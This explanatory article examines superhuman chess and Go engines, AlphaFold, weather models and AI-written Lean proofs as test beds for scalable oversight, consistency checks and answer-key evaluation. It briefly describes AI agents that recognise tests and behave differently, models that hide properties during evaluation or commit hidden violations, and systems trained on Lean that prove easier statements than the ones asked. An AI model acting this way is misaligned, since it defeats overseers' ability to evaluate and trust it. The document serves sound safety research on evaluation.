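# Chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting as tests of whether AI safety methods work above human level

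## Which systems already exceed human experts, and what they are used to test

Computer programs play chess and Go better than any person. Machine-learning models predict the shapes of proteins, and the weather several days ahead, more accurately on most measures than the methods scientists spent decades building. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, use some of these programs as test beds because they develop their methods mostly on AI whose work a competent person can check. For example, a reader can compare a language model's summary with the original report to see whether a safety method caught the mistakes. When a system is better than its judges, nobody can check its work this directly, and whether the methods still work is an open question.

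*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes why chess programs are hard to evaluate once they surpass humans. Anyone who knows the rules can see who won a game, but no person can reliably say whether a particular move by a program far stronger than the world champion was right, because that would take a better player than the program. General AI systems may become similarly hard to judge in many kinds of work at once. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds no principled argument that AI will stop improving when it matches the most capable people.

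Chess, Go, proteins and weather are also useful because some of their questions have answers that do not depend on the system or on anybody's opinion of it. A researcher can therefore try a checking method without knowing the answer and look up the answer afterwards.

### A classical chess engine

A chess engine is a program that picks moves. In the classical design, a search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function gives each position the search reaches a numerical score. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used it, and so does Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop.

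Suppose White can play move A or move B. Black has two replies to B, which lead to positions worth +0.1 and 0.0 to White. Black will choose the second, so B is worth 0.0. The engine then turns to A and finds a reply that leaves White at −2.0. It can reject A without looking at Black's other replies, because Black would choose one of them only if it were even worse for White. The rule that each side picks what is best for itself is called minimax, and skipping replies that can't change the engine's choice is called alpha-beta pruning.

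Stockfish uses alpha-beta pruning, which never changes the result of a search, but it also discards or shortens lines that merely look unpromising, which sometimes does. According to Stockfish's FAQ, version 15.1 followed about 1.5 moves per half-move at a depth of 50 half-moves, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. This lets the engine look much further ahead, but it misses some short forced mates that a plain minimax search would find.

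Stockfish's evaluation function has changed more than its search. In 2016 it was a weighted sum of features that experts had written by hand, such as material, mobility and king safety. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network alongside this formula and kept the same tree search, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. They deleted the handwritten formula in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*. Elo is a scale of playing strength, and a gap of that size predicts that the stronger side will take about 81% of the points.

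According to the release notes for Stockfish 19, the current version, the developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a network from Leela Chess Zero, the other leading free engine. An auditor who uses one of these engines to check the other therefore does not get two independent evaluations.

### Engines that learn by self-play

Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues built with no chess knowledge except the rules (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). AlphaZero's single neural network takes in a position and gives two outputs, which people often describe as coming from separate policy and value networks. The policy is a probability for each move, a first guess at which moves to consider. The value is a number between −1 (loss) and +1 (win) that estimates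 the result.

Monte Carlo tree search turns these guesses into a move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of possible continuations. At every step it adds a bonus to each move's average value so far and takes the move with the highest total. The bonus is large when the policy gives the move a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and that estimate enters the averages of all the moves on the path. After a fixed number of simulations, the engine plays the move it visited most. An engine's search budget is the number of positions it examines before it moves, counted in nodes, visits or simulations.

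Stockfish's minimax search scores a move by the opponent's best reply. Monte Carlo tree search averages the values of the replies it explores, so if the network underrates one strong reply, many harmless ones can outweigh it in the average until the search has visited it often enough.

AlphaZero learned from games against itself (self-play). The network started with random settings. After every game, training pushed the value towards the actual result and the policy towards the moves that the search had preferred, and the improved network played the next games. Within 24 hours AlphaZero was playing chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. In a 100-game match against the 2016 version of Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

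DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so researchers mostly work with open programs of the same type, such as Leela Chess Zero (usually called Leela) and KataGo, which plays Go. Volunteers donate the computing time that trains Leela. David Wu first released KataGo in 2019, and it can defeat the top professionals.

### Protein structures and weather forecasts

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can take months or longer to find the shape of one protein by methods such as X-ray crystallography. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It first collects related sequences from other organisms. If two distant places in the chain tend to change together across those sequences, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one place needs a matching change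 at the other. The network uses such patterns to predict the three-dimensional positions of the atoms and attaches a confidence score to each part of the prediction.

Physics-based weather forecasts solve equations for the motion and heat of the air on a supercomputer. A machine-learning weather model instead learns from past examples to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. The examples come from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model to produce a complete grid of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity. In a common design, the network predicts the grid six hours ahead from the current one. Forecasters feed each output back in as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps, and an error in one step carries into all later steps.

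### What "superhuman" means

In this field "superhuman" means performing better on average than the best human experts at a stated task under stated conditions. A superhuman system can still make mistakes. AlphaGo, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, was the better player over its 2016 match against the professional Lee Sedol, but it lost one of the five games, as Plaat recounts. Other definitions classify the same systems differently. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word for systems that outperform 100% of humans. It counts AlphaZero, Stockfish and AlphaFold as superhuman and puts Deep Blue and AlphaGo one level lower, with the top 1% of skilled adults. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also from Google DeepMind, counts Deep Blue as superhuman.

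The conditions in the definition matter because an engine's strength depends on its search budget. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives estimates for an AlphaZero-type Go program limited to 800 visits per move that range from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly above the best human player.

Chess and Go allow a fair comparison, since the engine and the person do the same task and one of them wins. With proteins it is harder to say who the human competitor is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls AlphaFold superhuman because it predicts structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. Those scientists used software to make their predictions, so AlphaFold is better than the software and the people who used it. It is not better than laboratory measurement, because biologists score its predictions against laboratory structures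 and count most disagreements as AlphaFold's errors. Weather models are even further from a contest with people, since they are compared with physics-based forecasts, which are also made by computer programs. The claim is that their average error against the weather that followed is lower.

The word "superhuman" has long been used loosely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, writes that many machines and nonhuman animals, including bats, are already superhuman in narrow domains. But studying bats would not teach us how to oversee AI. Narrow AI systems are useful for testing oversight because people cannot judge their individual outputs unaided, whether the output is a predicted protein structure or a chess move.

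### Superhuman play and perfect play

Perfect play means choosing, in every legal position, a move that keeps the best result obtainable against any opponent. A person can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly in an afternoon, and no machine can then do better, as the LessWrong entry *Relative ability* notes. A chess engine can be far stronger than every human and still play imperfectly, for example by making a move that gives up a winning position.

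*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compares Leela's moves with an endgame tablebase, a database that holds the exact result of every position with few enough pieces. In one position with at most four pieces, moving the king to d3 or d5 wins by force, while moving it to c3 leads to a draw. Leela's network valued c3 at 0.91, d3 at 0.85 and d5 at 0.39, and its policy also slightly favoured c3. With 1,600 simulations, the engine played c3 and gave up the win. Its average value for c3 remained the highest for the first 6,000 simulations, and it switched to a winning move only at about 12,000.

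Tablebases cover only positions with seven or fewer pieces, and nobody has solved chess from the starting position, though most players believe that perfect play by both sides gives a draw. An engine that played perfectly would always get the same result when it played itself from the same position. Haque and colleagues point out that self-play results vary, so even the best engines of this type must sometimes make mistakes.

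### Three kinds of method under test

Oversight means that people, or weaker systems they trust, judge a system's outputs and correct them. Researchers call the problem scalable oversight when the system may be more capable than its judges, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the goal as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In debate, one proposed protocol, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which made the better case. Researchers have not settled how much weaker the judge can be. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 study of weak language models judging strong ones, in which oversight was possible in some settings but failed when the capability gap was too large. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI company using a scalable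 oversight protocol in production. In chess, a researcher can vary the gap almost freely by asking a club player, a grandmaster or a deliberately weakened engine to judge the same moves.

A consistency check tests whether a system's answers to related questions can all be true together. In the general form stated by Fluri and colleagues, if some inputs stand in a relation P, then the correct answers must stand in a relation Q, and a person can verify both relations without knowing the correct answers. For example, a forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because the team could not win otherwise. A figure of 40% for the group stage would have proved that at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, though not which one. Passing the check doesn't prove that the answers are right, since a system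 can be consistent and wrong throughout.

Behavioural assurance is confidence based on how a system behaves in tests. If an engine plays 3,000 games drawn at random from the conditions of its normal use and never fails in some specified way, we can be 95% confident that such failures occur in fewer than about one game in a thousand. This bound applies only to games drawn in the same way, not to games against an opponent who searches for the failure. Superhuman Go programs have lost to adversarial policies, which are players trained only to beat them. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) accepts such tests as often adequate for narrow, well-specified properties, but rejects them as proof that a system has no hidden objective, because a model that hides a property during testing produces the same results as a model that never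 had it.

### Holding back the answers

To measure how well any of these methods works, a researcher needs the ground truth, which is the correct answer known independently of the system under test. In a held-back-answers design, the researcher runs the method without giving it the ground truth, then uses the ground truth to score the method.

Suppose a panel of chess masters reviews 1,000 endgame moves by an engine and flags 50 as mistakes. The researcher then checks the moves against the tablebase and finds that 40 changed the result of the game, including 20 that the panel flagged. The panel caught half of the real errors, and 30 of its 50 flags were false alarms.

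Agreement with the tablebase would be a poor score here. The panel agrees with the tablebase on 950 moves (the 20 errors it caught and the 930 good moves it left alone), but a reviewer who approved every move would agree on 960. When errors are rare, a useless method can score higher on agreement than a useful one, so the researcher has to report the share of errors caught and the share of flags that were false.

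The design fails if the answers leak into the method. For example, a panel that consults Stockfish with tablebase access left on is getting answers from the tablebase. This kind of leak shows in the log, because recent versions of Stockfish report a score close to 200 pawns when they find a forced route into a position that the tablebase lists as won. Forecasts of future weather avoid the problem, because nobody knows on Monday what Thursday's weather will be.

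### The question of transfer

The masters' score applies to endgames with few pieces. Using it to trust the same panel in the middle of a game, which tablebases don't cover, assumes that the panel does as well there. Transfer is the question of whether a safety finding from one system or field holds in another, especially a more capable or more general one. It arises between two parts of the same game, between Leela and Stockfish, and between a chess engine and a general AI agent that writes software or runs a business, where the difference is much larger.

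Concealment is the largest known difference between chess engines and AI agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that very capable agents might avoid open violations of the law while committing hidden ones, and notes that present agents often recognise when someone is testing them and then behave differently. An ordinary chess engine does neither. Its input is the position and the game so far, which look the same in a test as in a tournament, and its training rewarded only results on the board. Tests on engines therefore measure how well a method finds honest mistakes. If a method misses many of those, there is little reason to expect it to find errors that a system is hiding, but a method that does well on an engine such as Leela has still not been tested on hidden errors.

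A poor result in chess can also mislead, because an engine gives only a move and a number, without reasons. Debate requires a system that can argue for its answer and respond to objections, as a language model can. The masters who missed half of the engine's errors might have caught more if they could have questioned it.

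## Choosing a domain by how its answers can be checked

A test that relies on held-back answers can be no better than those answers. Researchers get ground truth from exact solutions, final results of games, laboratory measurements, later observations, stronger systems and formal proofs. These sources differ in the resources and time they need to produce an answer, the share of cases they cover and the kinds of errors they tend to contain.

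### Sources of ground truth

An exact solution is the best answer key where one exists. A computer works out each position once, and looking it up afterwards takes almost no computation. But chess tablebases, which store these solutions, stop at seven pieces, and researchers have solved Go only on very small boards. The usual error is a mismatch between the rules of the solution and those of the game being tested. Some tablebases ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so they list some positions as won that would be draws in a tournament.

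Two engines can play thousands of games overnight, and every game has a result, but the result does not show which moves were mistakes. If perfect play leads to a draw, the loser made at least one mistake, and the winner may have made some that the loser failed to punish. Game results are therefore a good measure of playing strength but a poor test of whether a judge can spot a bad move.

Laboratory measurements are slow and expensive, and they cover only the proteins that researchers chose to study and managed to measure. Flexible parts of a protein can be blurred or missing, and experimental conditions can affect the shape.

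Researchers can easily check weather forecasts against later observations, because weather services measure temperature and wind anyway and the wait is only as long as the forecast. Checking an election forecast may take years. A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether a stated probability was right, because events forecast at 70% should fail to happen three times in ten. Some outcomes can never be observed. Fluri and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a suspect will commit another crime. If the suspect goes to jail, nobody finds out what would have happened on release.

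A stronger system, such as the same engine with more search, can grade any chess or Go position within seconds. The grade is only an estimate, and the stronger system may share the errors of the system under test. In the four-piece endgame described earlier, an auditor who checked Leela's losing king move using Leela itself with 5,000 simulations would have marked it correct.

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in computer code. In Lean, the most widely used language for this, a mathematician writes the definitions, theorem and proof, and a program checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. The check takes little compute, but writing the theorem in code can be hard. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues read the 207 papers that this leading journal published between 2020 and mid-2026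 and rated how hard their main results would be to state in Lean. In ten months they wrote formal statements, without proofs, for the main results of 50 papers. These included 36 of the 40 papers rated easiest and none of the 74 in the two hardest groups, which depend on definitions that Lean's shared library does not yet contain.

| Field | Main source of answers | Cost | Delay | Cases covered | Typical error |
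|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Endgame tablebase | Almost nothing per lookup | None | Positions with seven or fewer pieces | Mismatch of rules |
| Go | Result of the game | Computing time | Minutes to hours | Every finished game, but no single move | A won game can contain mistakes |
| Protein structure | Laboratory measurement | High | Months or longer | Proteins that a laboratory managed to measure | Blurred flexible parts, effects of the experiment |
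| Weather | Later observation | Low | Hours to weeks | Most of the globe, through reanalysis where instruments are sparse | Instrument error, errors of the reanalysis model |
| Forecasts of events | Later outcome | Low | Days to years | Questions with a clear outcome and date | Disputed wording, one outcome per forecast |
| Mathematics | Formal proof | High to state, low to check | Hours to months | Results that Lean's library can express | The formal statement differs from the intended one |

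A researcher who needs to check thousands of individual decisions will probably start with chess endgames. If the main worry is that answers have leaked, forecasts of weather or other future events are safer. Mathematics suits debate because the other side can attack a written proof.

### The held-back-answers procedure

The procedure is the same in all of these fields.

1. Fix the method and its pass mark in writing. State which cases the test covers, what counts as an error, and how many missed errors and false alarms are acceptable. A researcher who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the method meets.
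2. Hide the key. Draw the cases at random from the kind of work the test is about, and give the answers to someone who takes no part in running the method. Check that neither the method nor its tools had access to the answers, including during training.
3. Run the method on every case and save its verdicts before anyone opens the key. Decide in advance whether "unsure" counts as a flag.
4. Reveal the key and sort the cases into errors flagged, errors missed, sound cases flagged and sound cases approved.
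5. Compare the share of errors missed and the share of sound cases flagged with the pass mark.

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether an AI reviewer can find mistakes in written proofs. She collects 200 proofs, 20 of them marked wrong in the answer key, and decides that the reviewer passes if it misses at most 25% of the wrong proofs and flags at most 10% of the sound ones.

| Invented numbers | Reviewer flags | Reviewer approves |
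|---|---|---|
| Key: wrong | 16 | 4 |
| Key: sound | 17 | 163 |

The reviewer misses 4 of 20 errors (20%) and flags 17 of 180 sound proofs (9.4%), so it passes. But with only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 6% to 44%. If it kept missing a fifth of the errors, she would need roughly 300 errors to show that the rate is below 25%, which would take about 3,000 proofs at one error per ten proofs.

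She then rereads the four proofs counted as misses and finds that the key was wrong about three of them, which are sound. The miss rate falls to 1 in 17, or 6%. This correction is unfair because she reread only the cases that counted against the reviewer, which could only improve its score. She should reread a random sample from each of the four groups.

Answer keys can be unreliable in practice. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a collection of written proofs with labels derived from Lean. Before the final quality control, a judge reread 99 of them and disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many sound steps had failed in Lean only because of how they were translated into code. Acceptance by Lean is therefore much stronger evidence about a proof than rejection.

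*KAPPA* (2026) reports a small real test of this type. Its system uses language models and Lean to check proofs in statistics papers, and the answer key was a set of corrections published after the papers. In three cases the system missed no published error and raised no false alarm. If each case counts as one error, catching all three is still compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%. Published corrections can also leak easily, because a language model may have read them in training.

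### Mathematics that machines wrote in 2026

Some open-ended tasks have no agreed answer. Fluri and colleagues point out that people may disagree about the right decision in a court case, so "better than the experts" is hard to define. The claim is clearer in mathematics because AI systems have solved problems that experts had failed to solve for years. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its model Astra had solved ten problems, each open for a decade or more, and Quartz reported that the company published complete Lean proofs of all ten.

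Earlier tests of mathematical ability avoided the difficulty of judging proofs. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, require a number or another definite object that a program can compare with the correct answer. The program does not check the reasoning. A benchmark also stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. OpenAI said that its existing benchmarks had reached this point before it turned to a larger set of problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026).

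On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. About 42% of the main results have Lean formalisations, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked at 38 families with prominent problems but did not run the Lean code. The headline result was labelled as formalised in 19 of them, and Lean covered only a companion result in five more.

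OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody has checked the whole collection. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most worried about those without Lean (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, late November 2026).

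The formalised part needs checking too, because Lean confirms that the code proves the formal statement, but not that the statement says what the mathematician meant. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanReviewBench* that one manuscript in the October collection requires a two-dimensional complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles, but its Lean version leaves out the restriction to two dimensions. OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges this. A project can also run without errors while its central theorem depends on the placeholder "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) handles the two problems separately, using an ordinary program to trace every placeholder and a language model to judge whether the statements match the paper. A mistake by the model can then mislabel a statement, but it can't make an unproved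 theorem look proved.

Even when a theorem is translated faithfully into Lean, a Lean proof of it does not show that the original written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, and Astra returned a correct proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). This is expected of a system that revises its code until Lean accepts it, because nothing in that process compares the code with the original text.

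They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The paper states that bounding a certain function and its first m derivatives requires m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the matching Lean theorem requires m + 5. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution of the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem can therefore be true while the paper contains steps that nobody has verified.

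A formally correct theorem can also be weaker than the one announced. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the proof gives only a weak form of existence, which does not meet the official description of the prize problem without further properties. Checking the proof in Lean cannot settle this, because the dispute is about what theorem the prize requires.

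Lean can accept a formal statement that does not match the original claim. *Paper2Lean* (2026) used AI to formalise 20 papers on optimisation. Lean accepted all 494 statements, but four experts judged only 473 of them faithful. Statements written by people can also be wrong. Browning and colleagues had carefully reviewed their 50 by hand, but AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. For another seven papers, the audits found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption it needed. AI review is useful, but it cannot yet serve as an answer key. The best of six models that Qiu and colleagues tested judged 82.7% of 197 statements correctly, and the labels used to score the models came from Astra, with a person deciding only the uncertain cases.

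These manuscripts still offer an unusual chance to test oversight. Reviewers could flag suspected errors in the unformalised ones now, and researchers could score the flags as Lean versions appear. If a reviewer correctly flags a faulty proof and Lean later accepts a different proof of the same theorem, a simple count would treat the flag as a false alarm. The formalised results also won't be a random sample. In the *Annals* project, Browning and colleagues stated results from 8 of 13 papers in combinatorics, 2 of 29 on partial differential equations and none of 16 on Lie groups. A reviewer's record in combinatorics would be weak evidence of how well they review the papers that most need a human reader.

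### Why cheap answers can mislead

Training works best in the fields where answers are easiest to check. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules of chess determine the result of each one. A contributor to a 2025 discussion on the Lean community's forum described training on Lean proofs in the same way, with the proof checker in the role of the rules. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning, told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies value the precision mathematics can add to machine learning. So a researcher who picks a domain because its answers are easy to check tends to pick one where AI systems have trained on the same kind of check.

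A safety method can look better than it is when tested on a system trained against a reliable checker, because few of that system's mistakes will be deceptive. Training against a reliable checker doesn't reward a wrong answer for looking convincing, whereas training on human ratings does whenever the answer misleads the raters.

The choice can also distort the result in the other direction. Training removes the errors that the checker catches and leaves those it can't catch. In mathematics, for example, an AI trained to satisfy Lean can succeed by proving a slightly easier statement than the one it was given. If the researcher then uses Lean as the answer key, a reviewer who correctly points out the change is marked as raising a false alarm.

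The published results are also a selection. If each of the 372 families answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about one in eleven of the problems it posed. Sutherland wants the failed attempts published too. They matter for oversight because reviewers who see only the attempts that passed the company's own filter face fewer errors, and probably subtler ones, than they would in the raw output.

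A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing an answer key that played no part in training. AlphaZero learned from the results of its games, not from tablebases, so tablebases were an independent check on it. Researchers have to confirm this for every engine, because developers can also use tablebases to correct training games. It also helps to test the same method in a field where answers take a long time to arrive, such as forecasting events, or on manuscripts that only human experts can judge. If the method catches 80% of errors in Lean-checked combinatorics and 50% in geometry papers that specialists spent months refereeing, the lower figure is the better guide to how it will perform on work that nobody can check easily.

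## Measuring strength far above the human level

If a panel of masters catches half of an engine's errors, that result applies only to the gap in strength between those masters and that engine. Chess and Go players express such gaps in Elo ratings, which work well when both sides sometimes win or draw but are hard to interpret when one side nearly always wins.

### The Elo formula

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If A's rating is D points above B's, A's expected score per game is

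E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For D = 400, the power of ten is 0.1, so A should score 1/1.1, or 91%.

| Rating difference | Expected score of the stronger side | Games the weaker side needs per point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 100 | 64% | 2.8 |
| 200 | 76% | 4.2 |
| 400 | 91% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 317 |
| 2,000 | 99.999% | 100,001 |

Testers mostly use the formula in reverse. If A scores a share S of the points, the estimated rating difference is 400 × log10(S/(1−S)), so a score of 75% means a difference of 191 rating points. A score of 100% gives no finite estimate. An engine that wins all 100 games against a grandmaster is probably at least 600 rating points stronger, but the result fits a gap of 1,000 about as well as a gap of 2,000.

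More games against people would help little. At a gap of 1,000 points, the person should score about one point in 317 games, but might score none or three by luck. Three points would put the estimated gap near 800, and none would make it infinite. Testers therefore compare engines with other engines or with their own older versions, or give the human player a head start.

### Engine rating lists

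CCRL, a group of volunteers who test chess engines, publishes some of the most widely used rating lists. Its Blitz list of 16 May was based on 1,961,809 games between 2,782 programs (CCRL, 2026). A program called Bayeselo finds the ratings that best fit all the results. Top engines rarely play weak ones, so engines of intermediate strength link their ratings. Stockfish 17.1 led the list at 3792, give or take 10 points, after scoring 62.2% against opponents rated 76 points lower on average.

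Game results determine only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the organisers have to choose the overall level by convention. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 comes from games between people. It is 910 points below the engine rating of 3792, but that gap can't be used to predict results, because no games connect the human and engine pools.

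The same engine can have very different ratings on lists from the same organisation. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and at 3829 for Chess324, which shuffles only the queen, bishops and knights. The 264-point gap is not evidence of how well Stockfish plays either game. Differences between engines on the same list are more meaningful, but they also vary from list to list. Stockfish 18 is 198 points ahead of Halogen 16 on the first list and 121 ahead on the second, which correspond to expected scores of 76% and 67%. The error margins, often under 10 points, account for chance in the games but not for the choice of conditions. Banks strongly advises readers to compare several lists.

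An engine's rating depends partly on hardware, because a faster computer lets the engine search more positions in the same time. CCRL adjusts for this by running Stockfish 10 as a speed test on each tester's machine and scaling the time limits to match an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013. A computer that runs the test twice as fast as the i7-4770K gets half the thinking time.

This adjustment can't settle comparisons with Leela, which runs its large neural network on a graphics card. Leela tied for 32nd on the Blitz list in May and for fourth on the Fischer Random list in September, but the two entries used different versions, networks and graphics cards. Schröder (2026) agreed with another contributor to *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, a thread about his own rating list, that no hardware configuration is fair to both Stockfish and Leela.

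Ratings can also drift as new engines enter the pool. When they rise without any improvement in play, this is called rating inflation. A contributor to *The latest CCRL update (1st August 2025)* (2025) suggests looking at old engines that have had no new versions. Their play has not changed, so any change in their ratings comes from the rating list.

### Draws and chosen openings

Strong engines draw most of their games from an ordinary starting position, which pulls their scores towards 50% and their ratings together. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026), posted in January, reports 3,000 games between a new version of Stockfish and an engine called Reckless. Stockfish won 670, drew 2,074 and lost 256. Its score of 56.9% means a lead of 48 Elo points. Without the draws, it won 72% of the games, which would mean a lead of 167 points. Both figures are correct, but only the first can be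 used to predict the score of another match under the same conditions.

If perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, an engine that never lost from there would look almost as strong as a perfect player, however badly it played in other positions. To get more decisive games, testers start from openings that already favour one side, and each engine plays both sides of every opening. In the Season 27 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which used openings of this kind chosen by Jeroen Noomen, 47% of games were draws, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025).

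The measured rating difference between two engines depends on the openings they play. Suppose the stronger engine wins 5 of 100 games from balanced openings and draws the rest. It scores 52.5%, a lead of 17 rating points. If the openings instead give one side a moderate advantage, it might win 80% of its games with the better side, lose 60% of those with the worse side, and draw the rest. It would then score 55%, a lead of 35 points. If the advantage is so large that the favoured side always wins, every pair of games ends 1–1 and the lead falls to zero. The African Chess Confederation's report on Season 23 describes such a "busted" opening at the start of the final.

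Playing each opening from both sides also makes a test more precise, because any advantage the opening gives one side mostly cancels within each pair of games. *Tablebase suggestion*, a 2026 forum thread, includes a 50,000-game test of Stockfish with and without six-piece endgame tablebases. Without them, Stockfish was 1.26 Elo points weaker, give or take 1.46. If every game had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 2.3 points, and matching the published precision would have taken about 120,000 games. Tablebases correct real endgame errors, but those errors affect the results of so few games that the rating hardly changes, so auditors who rely on ratings could miss them.

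Tournaments have far fewer games than the thousands CCRL uses. Stockfish beat Reckless in the TCEC Season 29 final in 2026 to win its 19th title, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. A contributor to *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) reported a score of 59–41, which implies a lead of 63 Elo points. If half the games were draws and we ignore the pairing, the margin of error is about 50 points. TCEC also uses much faster computers than CCRL's reference machine. The result shows which engine won under TCEC's conditions, but it is a weaker basis for a rating than CCRL's games.

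### Sequential tests of small changes

Stockfish's developers mostly want to know whether a small change to the program helps. They use Fishtest, which runs games between the changed and unchanged versions on volunteers' computers. Fishtest uses a sequential test, which checks the evidence as the games come in and stops when the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose the developers want to distinguish a gain of 2 Elo points from no gain. Two points raise the expected score from 50% to 50.29%. As results arrive, the program calculates how probable they would be if the gain were 2 points, divides that by their probability if the gain were zero, and takes the natural logarithm. It accepts the change if the logarithm reaches +2.94 and rejects it if the logarithm falls to −2.94. These thresholds are ±ln(0.95/0.05), which keeps the chances of accepting a change with no gain and of rejecting one with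 a 2-point gain each near 5%.

If 60% of the games are draws and the change really gains 2 points, the test stops after about 64,000 games on average, ignoring the benefit of pairs. A test with a fixed number of games and the same error rates would need about 131,000.

A 5% error rate lets through many useless changes when developers test many ideas. If 900 of 1,000 proposed changes do nothing, about 45 of those 900 will pass. Fishtest therefore normally repeats a successful test with more time per move, and only about two of the 900 would pass both tests.

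Fishtest, Stockfish's testing system, compares each change with the previous version, so it measures progress but not absolute strength. Adding up the gains of hundreds of accepted changes would exaggerate that progress, partly because a lucky result both makes a change more likely to be accepted and inflates its measured gain. Comparing whole releases avoids this problem. Stockfish reports a gain of up to 46 Elo points for version 18 over version 17, with four times as many game pairs won as lost. That gain corresponds to a score of only 56.6%, because many games are drawn.

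### How self-play ratings stretch

Self-play training produces a long series of gradually stronger networks. Developers have neighbouring networks in the series play each other and add up the differences in strength, usually starting near a network that plays at random.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used two KataGo networks with self-play ratings of 13,488.6 and 7,098.1. According to the Elo formula, the weaker network should score about one point in 10^16 games, which would take about 300 million years to play at one game per second.

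Nobody measured this gap directly. A chain of sixteen networks that each score 91% against the one before also produces a gap of 6,400 points, and each link needs only a short match. But the total is only right if the Elo formula holds along the whole chain. If A scores 91% against B, and B scores 91% against C, the odds are ten to one each time, so the formula gives A odds of a hundred to one against C, or 99%. If A scored only 95% in a direct match against C, the gap would be 512 points, not the 800 calculated from the chain. A small excess at each link adds up to thousands of points over a long chain, and a match between the first and last networks can't reveal it.

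Self-play ratings are particularly prone to overstating improvement. A network trained on games against its recent predecessors can learn to exploit their habits, which raises its rating even if other opponents don't share those habits. Testers can check for this by having the new network and a predecessor play the same set of unrelated opponents. If the new network gains 200 points in self-play and 120 against the unrelated opponents, 120 is the better estimate of its general improvement.

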